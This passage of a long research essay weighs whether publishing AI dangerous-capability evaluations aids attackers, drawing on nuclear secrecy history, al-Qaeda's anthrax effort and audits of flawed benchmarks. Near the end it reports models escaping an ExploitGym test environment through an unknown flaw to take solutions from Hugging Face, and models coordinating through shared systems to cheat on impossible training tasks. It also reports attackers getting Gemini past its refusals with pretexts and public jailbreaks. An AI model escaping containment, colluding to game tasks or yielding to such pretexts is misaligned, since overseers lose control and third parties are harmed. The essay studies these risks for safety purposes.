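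Some evidence suggests that controlled access need not hold back research. The UK Biobank holds genetic and medical data on 500,000 people and shares it under a common set of rules, and EBRC credits it with more than 18,000 scientific papers. But those researchers seldom had to work as fast as an epidemic demands. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) examines how the five-level plan would have worked in early 2020. Scientists posted the new virus's genome openly that January, and companies began designing vaccines within days. A committee that took a month to approve each request would have done real damage. Any such system needs a fast route for emergencies, which officials should probably rehearse in advance.

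Academic scientists also have little reason to restrict access voluntarily. Hiring and funding committees reward them for releasing tools that everyone can use, while a restricted tool has fewer users, and someone must pay to vet those users for years. A new rule cannot take back what is already on the internet, so these plans make most sense for data that nobody has produced yet.

### How silence became a clue

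Nuclear physicists faced these problems much earlier, and their experience shows that voluntary silence works only if every capable laboratory joins it. In 1939, soon after the discovery that uranium atoms can be split, the physicist Leo Szilard asked colleagues in the United States, Britain and France to keep quiet about results that might lead to a bomb. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris refused and published its measurements that spring. Within days of one of these papers, two scientists in Hamburg wrote to the German military about the possibility of a new explosive.

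The Americans tried again to withhold research in 1940, with more success. The physicist Gregory Breit organised a committee to review papers on uranium before journals printed them. The committee could postpone a paper until after the war, and the journal would record the date it arrived so that the author still got credit for being first. One paper with obvious military implications was not published until 1946. Szilard also persuaded Enrico Fermi not to publish a measurement of a material for reactors. German physicists, whose own measurement was misleading, turned to a much scarcer material. Historians disagree about how much this delayed the German programme, but it is one of the better examples of withheld research hindering an enemy.

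The same silence helped to alert the Soviet Union. In early 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a young physicist serving in the air force, visited a university library to see how foreign scientists had responded to one of his discoveries. He found that American and British journals had almost stopped mentioning the subject and that its best-known researchers had stopped publishing. He correctly concluded that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin that April. The physicists' silence had kept their results hidden but revealed that the subject mattered. Flyorov's letter may not have been decisive, because Soviet spies had already reported on the British programme.

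### A secret from birth

After the war, the United States replaced voluntary silence with law. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 restricts nearly all information about designing nuclear weapons and producing the material for them. Lawyers call this information "born secret" because it is secret as soon as it exists, without the usual decision by an official to classify it. This applies even if a private citizen works it out, and the information stays secret until the government releases it.

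The government tested this rule in court in 1979, when *The Progressive*, a political magazine, planned to print an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Its author, Howard Morland, had little scientific training and had relied on public sources and interviews. He and the magazine's editors wanted to show that secrecy was stifling public debate about nuclear weapons without keeping anyone safe. A federal judge blocked publication, reasoning that wrongly allowing the article could contribute to nuclear war, a far greater harm than wrongly restricting the press.

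The government's case weakened over the next six months. Officials had declassified sensitive weapons reports by mistake, and a researcher helping the defence found them on the open shelves of a government laboratory's library. Then a newspaper in Madison printed a letter by another amateur, Charles Hansen, who had worked out similar ideas. The government dropped the case the next day, and *The Progressive* published the article. No higher court had ruled, so courts have still not settled whether the born-secret rule is constitutional.

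Trying to suppress the article probably did more harm than the article would have done alone. Without the lawsuit, few people would have known whether to believe a freelance writer's account of the hydrogen bomb. The lawsuit made it public that government experts took the account seriously.

### What three beginners could learn from a library

The US government already had reason to doubt that secrecy about bomb design would hold. In 1964, the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, began an experiment to find out how easily another country could design a nuclear bomb. It hired physicists, three in all, who had recently finished their doctorates and knew nothing about weapons, and asked them to produce a design from public information. When they wanted to run a test, they described it on paper, and the laboratory's specialists told them what would have happened.

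The Nth Country experiment, as the laboratory called it, ended in 1967 after about three person-years of work. A heavily redacted summary, which the government released decades later, suggests that the specialists thought the design was credible. The experiment was in effect a dangerous-capability evaluation of people with access to a library. It resembles the internet-only half of the biology trial by Hong and colleagues, although the physicists had far more training than the trial's participants.

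Three talented people are a small sample, and the specialists' answers may have given them hints that a real team would have lacked. They also only had to produce a design. A country that wants a bomb needs fissile material, which is very hard to make, and governments have controlled that material more successfully than ideas. DNA suppliers control a similar step in biology, which is why Wittmann and colleagues call synthesis a choke point. If the knowledge can't be kept secret, a control on a physical step may still work. An evaluator deciding whether to publish a threat model should therefore ask what an attacker would still have to obtain after reading it.

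### Does secrecy weaken the people who use it?

The physicist Arthur Kantrowitz thought secrecy had a bigger drawback than any of these. In his 1989 essay *The Weapon of Openness*, he argued that a country that develops technology in secret will eventually fall behind one that works in the open. People in a secret project lose outside criticism and can't call on outside experts to settle their disagreements. Kantrowitz distinguished ordinary errors, which anyone can correct without embarrassing a powerful person, from "cherished errors", which powerful people have reasons to keep. Scientists who work in the open can expose a cherished error in a journal or at a conference, but Kantrowitz thought that in a secret project the person with more political support usually wins the dispute.

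Kantrowitz also thought that secrecy protects waste and corruption, which grow over time. He attributed the success of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, despite its secrecy, to the habits of open criticism its scientists brought with them and to the war, which kept them honest. On this view, secrecy works well in a short emergency, and its early success leads governments to keep it too long.

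The essay gives few examples, and its prediction of steady decline is hard to confirm. In the mid-1970s, the NSA was more than twenty years old but well ahead of the public on differential cryptanalysis. Defence companies have also worked in secret for decades without obviously getting worse. Ordinary businesses hide their products during development, although customers eventually test the results. A defender of Kantrowitz can answer that a secretive organisation would also hide its failures. That is true, but it makes the theory difficult to test.

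The disagreement is mainly about whether the harm from secrecy stays roughly constant or keeps growing. A government can reasonably accept constant harm for as long as the secret is valuable, but if the harm grows, every secret project needs an end date. The argument about cherished errors doesn't depend on the answer, and it applies quite directly to AI companies, where somebody powerful might prefer to explain away a test result that would delay a profitable model.

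### When each tool failed

| Tool | Where people used it | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Redaction | H5N1 papers; botulinum toxin | Health officials had no way to get the missing flu details; other laboratories couldn't check the toxin claim |
| Delay | Uranium papers; DNA screening | One laboratory refused in 1939; the later silence alerted Flyorov |
| Tiered access | DNA-screening data | No known leak, but sceptics depend on the committee's approval |
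| Review before the work | US rules on biology research | Broad definitions have left researchers unsure what they may do |
| Classification | Nuclear weapon design | Amateurs reached similar ideas from public sources, and the lawsuit advertised them |

Evaluators could avoid some of these failures by deciding what to withhold before they have a dangerous result. If a company publishes biology scores for every model and then stops, it gives competitors and attackers the kind of clue that Flyorov found in the library. If it always withholds the same parts, whether or not the results are alarming, outsiders learn much less from a gap in any one report. Evaluators could also arrange in advance how approved readers will get the withheld parts. The DNA-screening study had a committee, agreements and money in place for this when it was published. In the flu case, the advisers recommended redaction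 first and then found that nobody could deliver the missing pages.

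## Has published safety work ever shown attackers what to try?

There is no publicly known case of an attacker using a dangerous-capability evaluation as a guide. The closest thing to direct evidence is a 1999 message in which one of al-Qaeda's leaders wrote that Western warnings had drawn the group's attention to biological weapons. More recently, hackers have had little success using published tricks to get past a model's safeguards, though they have had rather more success with published security-testing tools.

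### Al-Qaeda and the Western warnings

On 15 April 1999, Ayman al-Zawahiri, then Osama bin Laden's deputy, wrote to the head of al-Qaeda's military committee about a book he was reading on chemical and biological weapons. He wrote that other countries had been thinking about these weapons since before the First World War, but that al-Qaeda had noticed them only after "the enemy drew our attention to them" with its frequent warnings about how easy they were to make. A *Wall Street Journal* reporter found the message on a computer he bought in Kabul after the US invasion, and the Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program* quotes it at length.

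Al-Zawahiri was describing an attention hazard from his own experience. The warning didn't need any technical detail to draw his attention. The article suggests that he may have been thinking of William Cohen, the US defence secretary, who held up a bag of sugar on television in 1997 and said that the same amount of anthrax could kill half of Washington. A photograph of Cohen with the bag reportedly also turned up in Afghanistan.

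Al-Qaeda began its programme, code-named "Yogurt", the next month with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000. Al-Zawahiri thought finding a specialist would be the fastest and cheapest approach. The first, a Pakistani microbiologist, failed to obtain a dangerous strain and complained that he had too little money. Al-Zawahiri dismissed him in 2000. His replacement, a former Malaysian army captain with a bachelor's degree, worked in a laboratory in Kandahar until the invasion forced al-Qaeda to abandon it. Malaysian police arrested him that December. The programme never produced a usable anthrax weapon.

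The message is good evidence because al-Zawahiri was writing privately to a colleague and had no obvious reason to invent the story. But it is only one message, and there are other explanations for al-Qaeda's interest. George Tenet, a former head of the CIA, traced it to the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995. The Jamestown Foundation's *Al-Qaeda's WMD Strategy Prior to the U.S. Intervention in Afghanistan* suggests that frustration with a stalled nuclear programme may have played a part. Bin Laden had already called acquiring weapons of mass destruction a religious duty in 1998, so the warnings probably steered an existing ambition towards biology rather than creating it.

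The warnings also seem to have misled al-Qaeda, since the weapon turned out to be much harder to make than al-Zawahiri had gathered. A warning that explained the difficulties might have deterred him, but a detailed explanation would have come close to a threat model.

### A warning without the molecules

In 2022, Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues published *Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery*, a warning based on a result that had surprised them. Some of them worked at a small American company whose drug-design software normally steers away from toxic molecules. They had the software look for toxic molecules instead, for a Swiss conference on the misuse of science. In under six hours it produced 40,000 candidates, including a known nerve agent and many new molecules that it predicted would be more toxic. The scientists made none of the molecules and left the new ones out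 of the paper.

In Bostrom's terms, they withheld the data and published the idea. They could hardly have left the idea out, because their warning was that anyone with similar software could do the same thing. They acknowledged that they could erase the molecules but not the knowledge of how to recreate them.

No known attack has drawn on the paper, perhaps partly because a list of new poisons doesn't solve an attacker's main problem. The attacker would still have to make the chemical and find out whether the software's prediction was right, and well-known nerve agents are already deadly enough.

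### Where people who misuse AI get their methods

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model past its safeguards. People have been sharing jailbreaks for years. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) cites an earlier study that found 131 communities sharing them on platforms such as Reddit and Discord. Google's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (2025) describes the jailbreak attempts Google had seen against its Gemini models as basic and relying on publicly available prompts.

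Computer Weekly reports only a "handful" of attempts to use public jailbreak prompts on Gemini. In one, a state-backed hacking group pasted in public prompts and added simple coding requests. Gemini wrote one harmless conversion script and refused the next request. Fortune (2025) reports that a group also tried several public jailbreaks to get code for flooding a website with traffic. Attackers do sometimes copy published prompts, but both hobbyists and researchers publish jailbreaks, so these cases don't show that the attackers were reading safety research.

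Attackers can also get help from a model by giving a plausible excuse, and they don't need a research paper to think of one. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025), a regular report from the company's threat intelligence group, describes a China-linked hacker whose request Gemini refused. Gemini helped after the hacker claimed to be taking part in a hacking competition, and the hacker then used the same excuse for other requests. An Iranian group pretended to be a student finishing a university project.

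*Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025) looked at more than two million real conversations and found that jailbreak attempts were no more complex than ordinary requests. Researchers have published far more powerful methods, including automated ones, and the paper warns that sophisticated academic attacks could do widespread harm before developers adapt. Perhaps most attackers don't read the research. The few who do may also be better at escaping notice, in which case companies would mainly catch the less skilled attackers.

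The evidence that attackers use published security tools is clearer. The February edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a Chinese state group that told Gemini it was trying out Hexstrike, a public tool that lets an AI model run security tests, and then had Gemini analyse test results from specific American targets. Another group pasted the instructions for open-source tools into Gemini and asked it to explain them.

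In May, Google reported that attackers were experimenting with a public collection of more than 85,000 real software flaws, which somebody had packaged as a plug-in for an AI coding tool. Researchers had reported the flaws to a Chinese website between 2010 and 2016, so the software's makers have presumably fixed most of them. The attackers wanted the collection because a model could learn from it to look for flaws the way an expert does. Coordinated disclosure wouldn't have prevented this, because a model can still learn from a flaw that has been fixed.

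Google also saw attackers using AI agents alongside deliberately vulnerable practice systems, apparently to make their attacks more reliable before using them on real targets. An evaluator who publishes the environment for a hacking test gives attackers another place to practise.

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), Guru, Moix and Klein examined 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned over the previous year for malicious hacking. They gave each a risk score based on the attacker, the model's contribution and the actual or likely damage. An espionage group that had broken into government and infrastructure targets in several countries scored highest. It had connected open-source security-testing tools to Anthropic's Claude Code, which then carried out much of the operation without waiting for instructions.

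That group used 30 attack techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts did. It stood out for the software it had built around the model. Evaluators build similar software to draw out a model's capabilities, so a detailed write-up of that software would probably help such a group more than a list of test questions. Google reported in November that attackers were increasingly moving from simple prompts to systems of several cooperating agents.

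Other misusers rely on methods older than AI. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* covers Russian and Iranian propaganda campaigns built on invented journalists and a fake research centre. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that much of the centre's published material appeared to be original work by local staff who didn't know they were working for Russians.

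Criminals who want a model without safeguards can also download one. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) found members of criminal forums sharing instructions for running "uncensored" open models on their own computers. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026) describes groups that trade retrained models as well as prompts. For these people, a published jailbreak of a well-defended commercial model matters only if that model is much more capable than the ones they can download.

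### Can a ranking help an attacker choose a model?

Al-Zawahiri wanted a specialist. Someone in his position today might look for a capable AI model that could be prompted into helping, and public rankings would make one easier to find.

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI safeguards, publishes results for named models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. The biology and chemistry pages each cover 54 models and show how often a jailbreak succeeds in a single attempt. Gray Swan keeps the test questions private. It also pays members of the public to attack models in competitions. In the latest competition, in November 2026, 0.3% of attempts succeeded against the most resistant of 24 models and 11.4% against the least resistant.

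These figures are useful to a hospital choosing a chatbot or a regulator deciding which developer to question. But someone looking for help with a weapon can use the same ranking to find the models that scored worst.

The usual reply is that attackers can find this out by trying. An attacker could usually tell the weakest model in the November competition from the strongest in an afternoon. If every attempt on a given model had the same chance of success, the attacker would need about nine attempts on average to break the weakest and more than 300 to break the strongest. After 40 attempts on each, the attacker would have a 99% chance of at least one success against the weakest model and an 11% chance against the strongest.

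Testing all 54 models this way would take more than 2,000 attempts, many of them on services that watch for this behaviour and ban people for it. The success rates also come from people who like breaking models and are good at it. Gray Swan reports that 4,508 competitors made 5.7 million attempts, but only about a quarter of the competitors ever broke a safeguard. A beginner who failed 40 times might give up on a model that a more skilled attacker would have broken. The ranking therefore saves experts some time and gives beginners information they might not have found alone.

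A weak safeguard is dangerous only if the model can give an attacker useful information, so an attacker would also want to know which models are most capable. Capability scores are often public too. A list of models with weak safeguards and a list of models that score well on virology are each fairly harmless, but an attacker could combine them to find the models to try first.

Reporting a weak safeguard privately before publishing works for hosted models but not for ones that people can download. However, Google's *The evolving role of the red team* points out that attackers can easily modify downloadable models to remove the safeguards altogether. A determined attacker therefore learns very little from how these models rank on a jailbreak test.

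### Is information what attackers lack?

Al-Zawahiri had a shelf of books and a list of articles from leading medical journals, but he lacked a trained person, a dangerous strain and a serious budget. If his case is typical, one more publication makes little difference to most attackers.

The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues is the best public test of this because both groups could use the whole internet. The researchers randomly assigned participants, mostly undergraduates, to the two groups. They gave them a well-equipped laboratory and a goal for each task, but no procedure or list of materials. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from. Only 5 of the 76 people with internet access alone finished the core tasks, so the published information wasn't enough for most beginners.

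AI models helped most with growing cells, which 68.8% of the AI group managed, compared with 55.3% of the others. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. On a harder task, the models frequently got details wrong. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Over the eight weeks, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

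The researchers had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish. At the actual completion rates, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled a participant's odds of success.

The trial was easier than real life in some ways, because participants didn't have to set up a laboratory, obtain materials or combine the tasks into one project. It was harder in others, because they could work only four hours a day and had no trained scientist among them. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. No comparable laboratory trial using the much better models of late 2026 appears to be public.

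The trial is weak evidence about more skilled people. Shevlane and Dafoe would expect someone with a biology degree and good lab skills to gain more from a publication, and that person might need only the fact the beginners lacked. Al-Zawahiri's second specialist had roughly that level of education.

Hong and colleagues' paper records how many people completed each step, which is valuable to anyone studying AI's effects but also shows where beginners get stuck. An advisory board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security assessed the risks and authorised publication. Two of the trial's funders each had a representative on the board. One of these funders was the Frontier Model Forum, whose members develop the models.

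### Christiano's case for sharing

Paul Christiano, who helped start the evaluation group now called METR, argued in 2023 that evaluators should generally share what they know about AI capabilities, including tests, results and even some details of how to build better agents. He accepted that this would encourage more investment in AI but thought it would still make the world safer.

His main reason was that people who underestimate AI take too few precautions. A company won't protect a model from theft if it thinks the model is harmless, and governments rarely act on dangers they don't believe in. Even a cautious developer can fail by assuming, for example, that a model can't tell a test from real use, though models now often can.

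Christiano also thought that sharing would speed up AI only slightly. People who build models already have a good sense of what their models can do, so a published evaluation mostly informs everyone else. Earlier investment also uses up easy improvements that companies would otherwise make later, when time is more valuable. In what he called a wild guess, he put the benefits of sharing at five to ten times the harm from speeding up AI. He also guessed that a realistic improvement in public understanding could cut the risk by tens of percent.

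With these numbers, Christiano was comparing the benefits with the harm from faster AI progress. He was mostly concerned with AI systems escaping human control, and wasn't estimating how much a publication might help a terrorist. For that risk, his argument that publication mainly informs outsiders also counts against publishing, because those outsiders would include the would-be attackers who know least as well as the legislators who need to know.

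Publication can't be undone, but Christiano didn't think secrecy was a safe default either, because keeping the public ignorant of AI's abilities could also end in catastrophe. That argument is persuasive for general results, such as the finding that a model can do the work of a skilled hacker, but much less so for the detailed threat model behind a biology test, which few people need to read to take the danger seriously. Christiano also expected sharing to matter most in the first few years, while people were still likely to be surprised. By late 2026, far fewer people need to see an evaluation to know that AI is powerful.

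### Why a lack of known cases proves little

Evaluators have published dangerous-capability tests for only about three years. If these publications led to one serious attack every ten years on average, which most people would consider far too many, there would still be about a 74% chance of seeing none in the first three years. A clean record so far is therefore only weak evidence that publishing is safe.

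Even after an attack, investigators may never learn what inspired it. Attackers seldom list their sources, and the evidence about al-Qaeda survived only because somebody stole a computer and sold it to a journalist. Intelligence agencies may have better evidence, but they have good reasons to keep it classified. Evidence that publishing deters attackers is also hard to find, since nobody can count the attackers who gave up after reading an accurate account of the difficulties.

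Threat reports from AI companies fill some of the gap, but they cover only the people the companies catch. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) includes a chapter on biological misuse, and WDBO reports that the company blocked research that could have led to biological weapons. Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable or new and says they aren't typical, so they don't show how common such attempts are. A company can also see what users typed but not what they had read beforehand, and it can't see how people use models they have downloaded and run on their own computers.

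Developers could improve this record fairly easily by searching the prompts they already keep from banned accounts for passages copied from published benchmarks, papers and system cards. A report of no such passages across thousands of banned accounts would cover only people who got caught, but it would be better evidence than anyone has now.

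## Which gives better tests, open or closed development?

Keeping a test secret may deny attackers a few hints, but publishing it lets outsiders check it for mistakes. They have found many in published tests and reports, often ones that made a model look less capable than it was. However, developers can train on published questions, and models can recognise them. Nobody seems to have directly compared open and closed versions of the same test, so the evidence shows more about how each approach goes wrong than about which is better overall.

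### What outsiders found in companies' reports

In September 2024, OpenAI released its o1-preview model. The company said the model could help trained experts plan a chemical or biological attack but couldn't meaningfully help novices, who would lack hands-on laboratory skills. If OpenAI had concluded that the model could meaningfully help novices, its own rules would have required stronger safeguards before release.

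In *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear*, Luca Righetti, who worked for the funder Open Philanthropy, examined OpenAI's tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks. OpenAI relied on three multiple-choice tests for laboratory skills. Righetti argued that such a test can rule out a danger only if the model clearly fails it and passing it is clearly easier than helping a real novice.

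The final model scored 81% on ProtocolQA, a test of finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. The test's makers had found that experts with Google scored about 79%, but OpenAI left this out of its report. The model scored 69% on a test of know-how that papers seldom spell out. OpenAI gave no expert score for that test, so readers couldn't tell whether 69% was a failure. The model clearly trailed experts on a test about copying and joining DNA, scoring 39.4% against their 60%, though the experts could use specialised software and the model couldn't. Four of the five results that OpenAI reported for this 41-question test were exactly 39.4%, which made Righetti wonder whether the measurement had gone wrong.

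This showed that OpenAI's tests couldn't support the company's conclusion, but it didn't show that o1-preview was dangerous. Righetti thanked OpenAI for publishing enough to make the criticism possible and noted that other companies published much less about their methods.

Epoch AI came to a similar view in June 2025 after reviewing eight developers' biological evaluations. It found no information on whether four of them (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek) had tested for biological risk. Publicly described benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests, half of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Epoch AI thought it could clearly interpret only the results from these benchmarks.

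Anthropic's trial of whether Claude Opus 4 helped people plan to acquire a biological weapon shows the problem with leaving out details of a test. The company counted a fivefold improvement over people with only the internet as a significant additional risk. Those people scored 25%, so a fivefold improvement would be 125%, which is possible only if scores can go above 100%. Anthropic didn't say whether they could. Publishing the range of possible scores is very unlikely to help an attacker, though Epoch AI accepted that some other details might.

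*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) found that every developer it compared was weak at giving examples of test material and at listing the elicitation conditions in detail. Publishing either in full can be hazardous. But when a company doesn't describe its elicitation, outsiders have to repeat the test to find out whether the company tried hard enough.

Outside researchers have sometimes gotten higher scores from a model than its developer did. Zach Stein-Perlman's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* describes a set of hacking tests on which Meta's model scored 5%. Other researchers gave the model better tools and prompts, and it scored 100%. The model turned out not to have dangerous hacking skills, but Meta's tests hadn't shown that. On some AI research tasks, the evaluation group METR got a score of 0.51 from a Claude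 model that had scored 0.21 in Anthropic's tests, although Anthropic says the two figures aren't directly comparable.

Outsiders can also question whether a test measures the right skill. ProtocolQA uses published procedures with mistakes inserted, and Epoch AI pointed out that a real attacker could look up the correct version. *What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis, 2026) adds that spotting a planted mistake is not direct evidence that a model can help someone work out why an experiment failed. Picking the right answer from a list is also easier than coming up with it unaided.

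The maker of BioLP-bench, another test of finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, gave an example in a comment on Righetti's post. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet got similar scores on ProtocolQA, 53% and 48%, but on BioLP-bench GPT-4o scored 17% and Claude 7.1%. Someone who saw the results of only one of these tests could badly misjudge how the two models compared.

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that their makers often confuse a convenient measure with the harm they care about. For instance, halving a model's score for toxic language doesn't necessarily halve the harm it does.

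*AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) draws on hundreds of papers to examine the same gap between biological test scores and actual danger. Turner, a data scientist who spent years in biodefence, tried to fact-check the review with a team of AI agents. Nearly every model refused at some point because of the subject, and Turner finished the job by hand. Safeguards meant to stop attackers can also slow down the people who check the tests.

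Most of these critics needed only scores, descriptions of the method and a few examples, which a company can often publish even when it keeps the test questions private.

### How many published questions are wrong?

People need to see a test's questions to find wrong answers in its key, and published tests contain a surprising number of wrong answers. Righetti cites checks of two popular benchmarks. In GPQA, a set of graduate-level science problems, only 74% of the questions had uncontroversially correct answers. In MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, only 43% of the virology questions were free of errors.

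More recent audits have found similar problems in other subjects. *SALUS* (2026) manually checked 200 randomly chosen tasks from BIRD, a benchmark in which models turn ordinary questions into database queries, and found errors in 68 of them (34%). BIRD's makers had reviewed the benchmark themselves, but the update they published in November 2025 left 47 of those 68 tasks unchanged. Publishing a test lets outsiders find its mistakes, but doesn't ensure that they get fixed.

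Physicists found an even larger effect. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports an expert audit of answers that three public-source benchmarks had marked wrong. In 148 of 152 cases, the auditors blamed the benchmark or its grading software rather than the model. After they removed flawed questions and repaired the grading, average scores rose by 46 percentage points. This increase may be slightly too large, because the auditors checked only answers marked wrong and would have missed wrong answers that the grader accepted.

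A mistake like this makes a model look less capable than it is. That matters more in a dangerous-capability evaluation than in an ordinary benchmark, because a model that gives correct and dangerous answers gets a low score and appears safe, which can put people at risk.

Auditors make mistakes too. *Auditing the Audit* (2026) describes an attempt to check whether models' answers depended on how a question was laid out. For two benchmarks, the software that wrote the final prompts ignored the layout changes, so the models saw the original layout each time. An auditor who missed this would have concluded that the models were consistent. The researchers published a log of their errors and fixes so that readers could check the audit.

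Repairs can also introduce new flaws. *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items* (2026) discusses an audit in which Balepur and colleagues checked twelve benchmarks and had AI models rewrite flawed questions from one of them. Their checking software found new flaws in 56% to 68% of the rewritten questions. The software may have been wrong about some of these, but a company probably shouldn't let a model correct its biology test without an expert reading the result.

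### Hard questions and broken ones

Many public tests also stop being useful because models get nearly everything right, which researchers call saturation. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models had quickly approached the top score on most public biology benchmarks, with the Virology Capabilities Test a notable exception. Epoch AI and the WMDP paper both found high scores much harder to interpret than low ones.

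One response is to write harder tests. Righetti argues for this in *Dangerous capability tests should be harder*, because a model that passes an easy biology exam might only be repeating textbook facts. In one version, people would get three months to attempt a difficult practical task, and anyone who succeeded would receive a large payment. If people without AI also succeeded often, the model wouldn't be making much difference.

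In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) give a more hopeful account of existing tests. They used item response theory, a statistical method that estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each test-taker together. Many tasks were no longer informative about current models, but a set of harder ones still were. Recent models had improved most on difficult tasks that researchers think are relevant to real-world risk.

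A question can be hard for models because its answer key is wrong. After models were tested on *BioEVAL* (2026), a bioengineering benchmark, experts checked 40 of its questions. They wanted changes to 16 of the 20 hardest, compared with 5 of the other 20. As models improve, evaluators depend more on the few questions that models still get wrong. Some of those will be faulty, so they need especially careful checking.

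### Why closed tests look cleaner

Few error rates have been published for closed tests, which makes these tests look better than they may be. Suppose an open test and a closed test each contain 100 flawed questions, and each reviewer has a 10% chance of noticing any given flaw. If twenty people independently review the open test, they will find about 88 of its flaws. If two people review the closed test, they will find about 19. The open test will then look more than four times as bad, although both tests have the same number of flaws.

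Disclosure can also hurt a company's reputation, so ranking companies by their number of known mistakes rewards those that disclose the least. OpenAI disclosed enough detail for Righetti to write a long critique, while a company that published one reassuring sentence gave its critics almost nothing to examine.

The most relevant tests are likely to get the least outside scrutiny. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* explains that a valid test should follow a specific threat model as closely as possible, which may mean keeping the whole dataset private and giving up that scrutiny. SecureBio thinks detailed descriptions of the method and private access for auditors partly make up for this.

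A closed test can still be checked well. BioEVAL's makers arranged their own expert review, and a company could hire twenty reviewers under confidentiality agreements. But the company has to pay the reviewers, choose them well and act on the flaws they find, while rivals and critics will often check a public test for free.

### What memorised answers do to a score

Publishing a test makes contamination more likely, and the simplest effect of contamination is easy to calculate. If the model has memorised a share q of the questions and gets a share a of the rest right, then

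observed score = q + (1 − q)a

Suppose the model has memorised 30% of the questions and would otherwise answer 40% correctly. It gets all the memorised questions right and 40% of the rest, so its score is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.58, almost one and a half times the 0.40 it would have scored without memorisation.

A score that overstates a model's dangerous skills leads to excessive caution, while one that understates them may lead to the release of a dangerous model. The table compares a weak model with a strong one when something has gone wrong with 30% of the questions. The evaluator treats a score of 60% as the warning level.

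| What went wrong with 30% of the questions | Weak model (true accuracy 40%) | Strong model (true accuracy 70%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40% | 70% |
| The model has memorised the answers | 58% | 79% |
| The grader rejects correct answers | 28% | 49% |
| The developer has trained the model to refuse them | 28% | 49% |

Memorisation raises both models' scores, so the strong model still scores above the warning level. Bad grading and training to refuse both push its score below that level. Contamination is still a serious problem, because a few more memorised questions would set off a false alarm for the weak model. A company could also dismiss a high score by claiming that its model had seen the answers.

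An evaluator can estimate q with a private set of questions of the same difficulty. If the model scores 58% on the public set and 40% on the private one, q = (0.58 − 0.40) ÷ (1 − 0.40) = 0.3. This is one reason to split a benchmark into public and private parts. The 122 questions that Li and colleagues kept out of WMDP might still work for this. Two models scored about the same on the public and private biology questions in 2024, so a large gap today would suggest that something had changed. But the private questions are more sensitive, so a model might also score lower on them by refusing to answer.

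There is little direct evidence on how much memorisation affects biological tests. Auditors can search the web for a benchmark's questions, but finding one doesn't prove that a particular developer trained on it. The developer could search its own training data, which outsiders usually can't see.

Developers can also train to a test on purpose. Gal (2024), in *Towards a Science of AI Evaluations*, describes running a competition for software that marks brain tumours on scans and flags where it might be wrong. Contestants had an incentive to find loopholes that would raise their scores without making the software safer, so the organisers had to revise the scoring for the following year. SecureBio warns that AI companies could game dangerous-capability tests too, but doesn't accuse any of doing so.

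Keeping questions secret only partly prevents developers from tailoring a system to a test. Gal points out that a contestant who submits many versions, learning only whether each one raised the score, can still tailor a system to questions they have never seen. A company that repeatedly runs a private biology test while adjusting its model could do the same, even by accident. Evaluators can limit this by holding back a final set of questions and using it only once.

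### Keeping the answers from the model

The model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns is becoming more common. Publishing a test can make it easier to recognise, because the model's training data may include the questions or a description of them. But keeping the test private wouldn't remove the problem, because its questions can still look like test questions.

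The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is an extreme case of a model behaving differently in a test. The test was ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether AI agents can turn software flaws into working attacks. The software developer Simon Willison notes that the ExploitGym paper appeared on 11 May, about two months before the break-in became public.

OpenAI ran the test without the filters that normally stop its models from hacking, to measure the most the models could do. The test environment had no direct internet access but could install software through an internal service. The models found an unknown flaw in that service and used it to get out and reach the solutions on Hugging Face's systems.

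The models obtained the solutions even though they weren't stored in the test environment. A fully secret benchmark would have given the models fewer clues for guessing where the answers were, but models that can escape from a test might search the developer's own computers instead. Evaluators who withhold answers from the public now also have to store them where the model can't reach them, or write tasks that need no stored solution.

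After a run like this, evaluators can't use the score to measure how well the models solve the puzzles. But the models broke into a real company, which is better evidence of hacking ability than the test was designed to provide.

Badly made tasks may have contributed to the break-in. Weeks before it, according to a timeline CSIS cites, OpenAI accidentally gave models impossible tasks during training, and the models used shared systems to coordinate and cheat. OpenAI fixed the immediate flaws and resumed training, but within days the models had rebuilt their channel for coordinating, which they later used in the break-in. These were internal training tasks, so publishing ExploitGym didn't cause that part of the problem. A reviewer who noticed that the tasks were impossible might have prevented some of it.

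### Is a low score inability or refusal?

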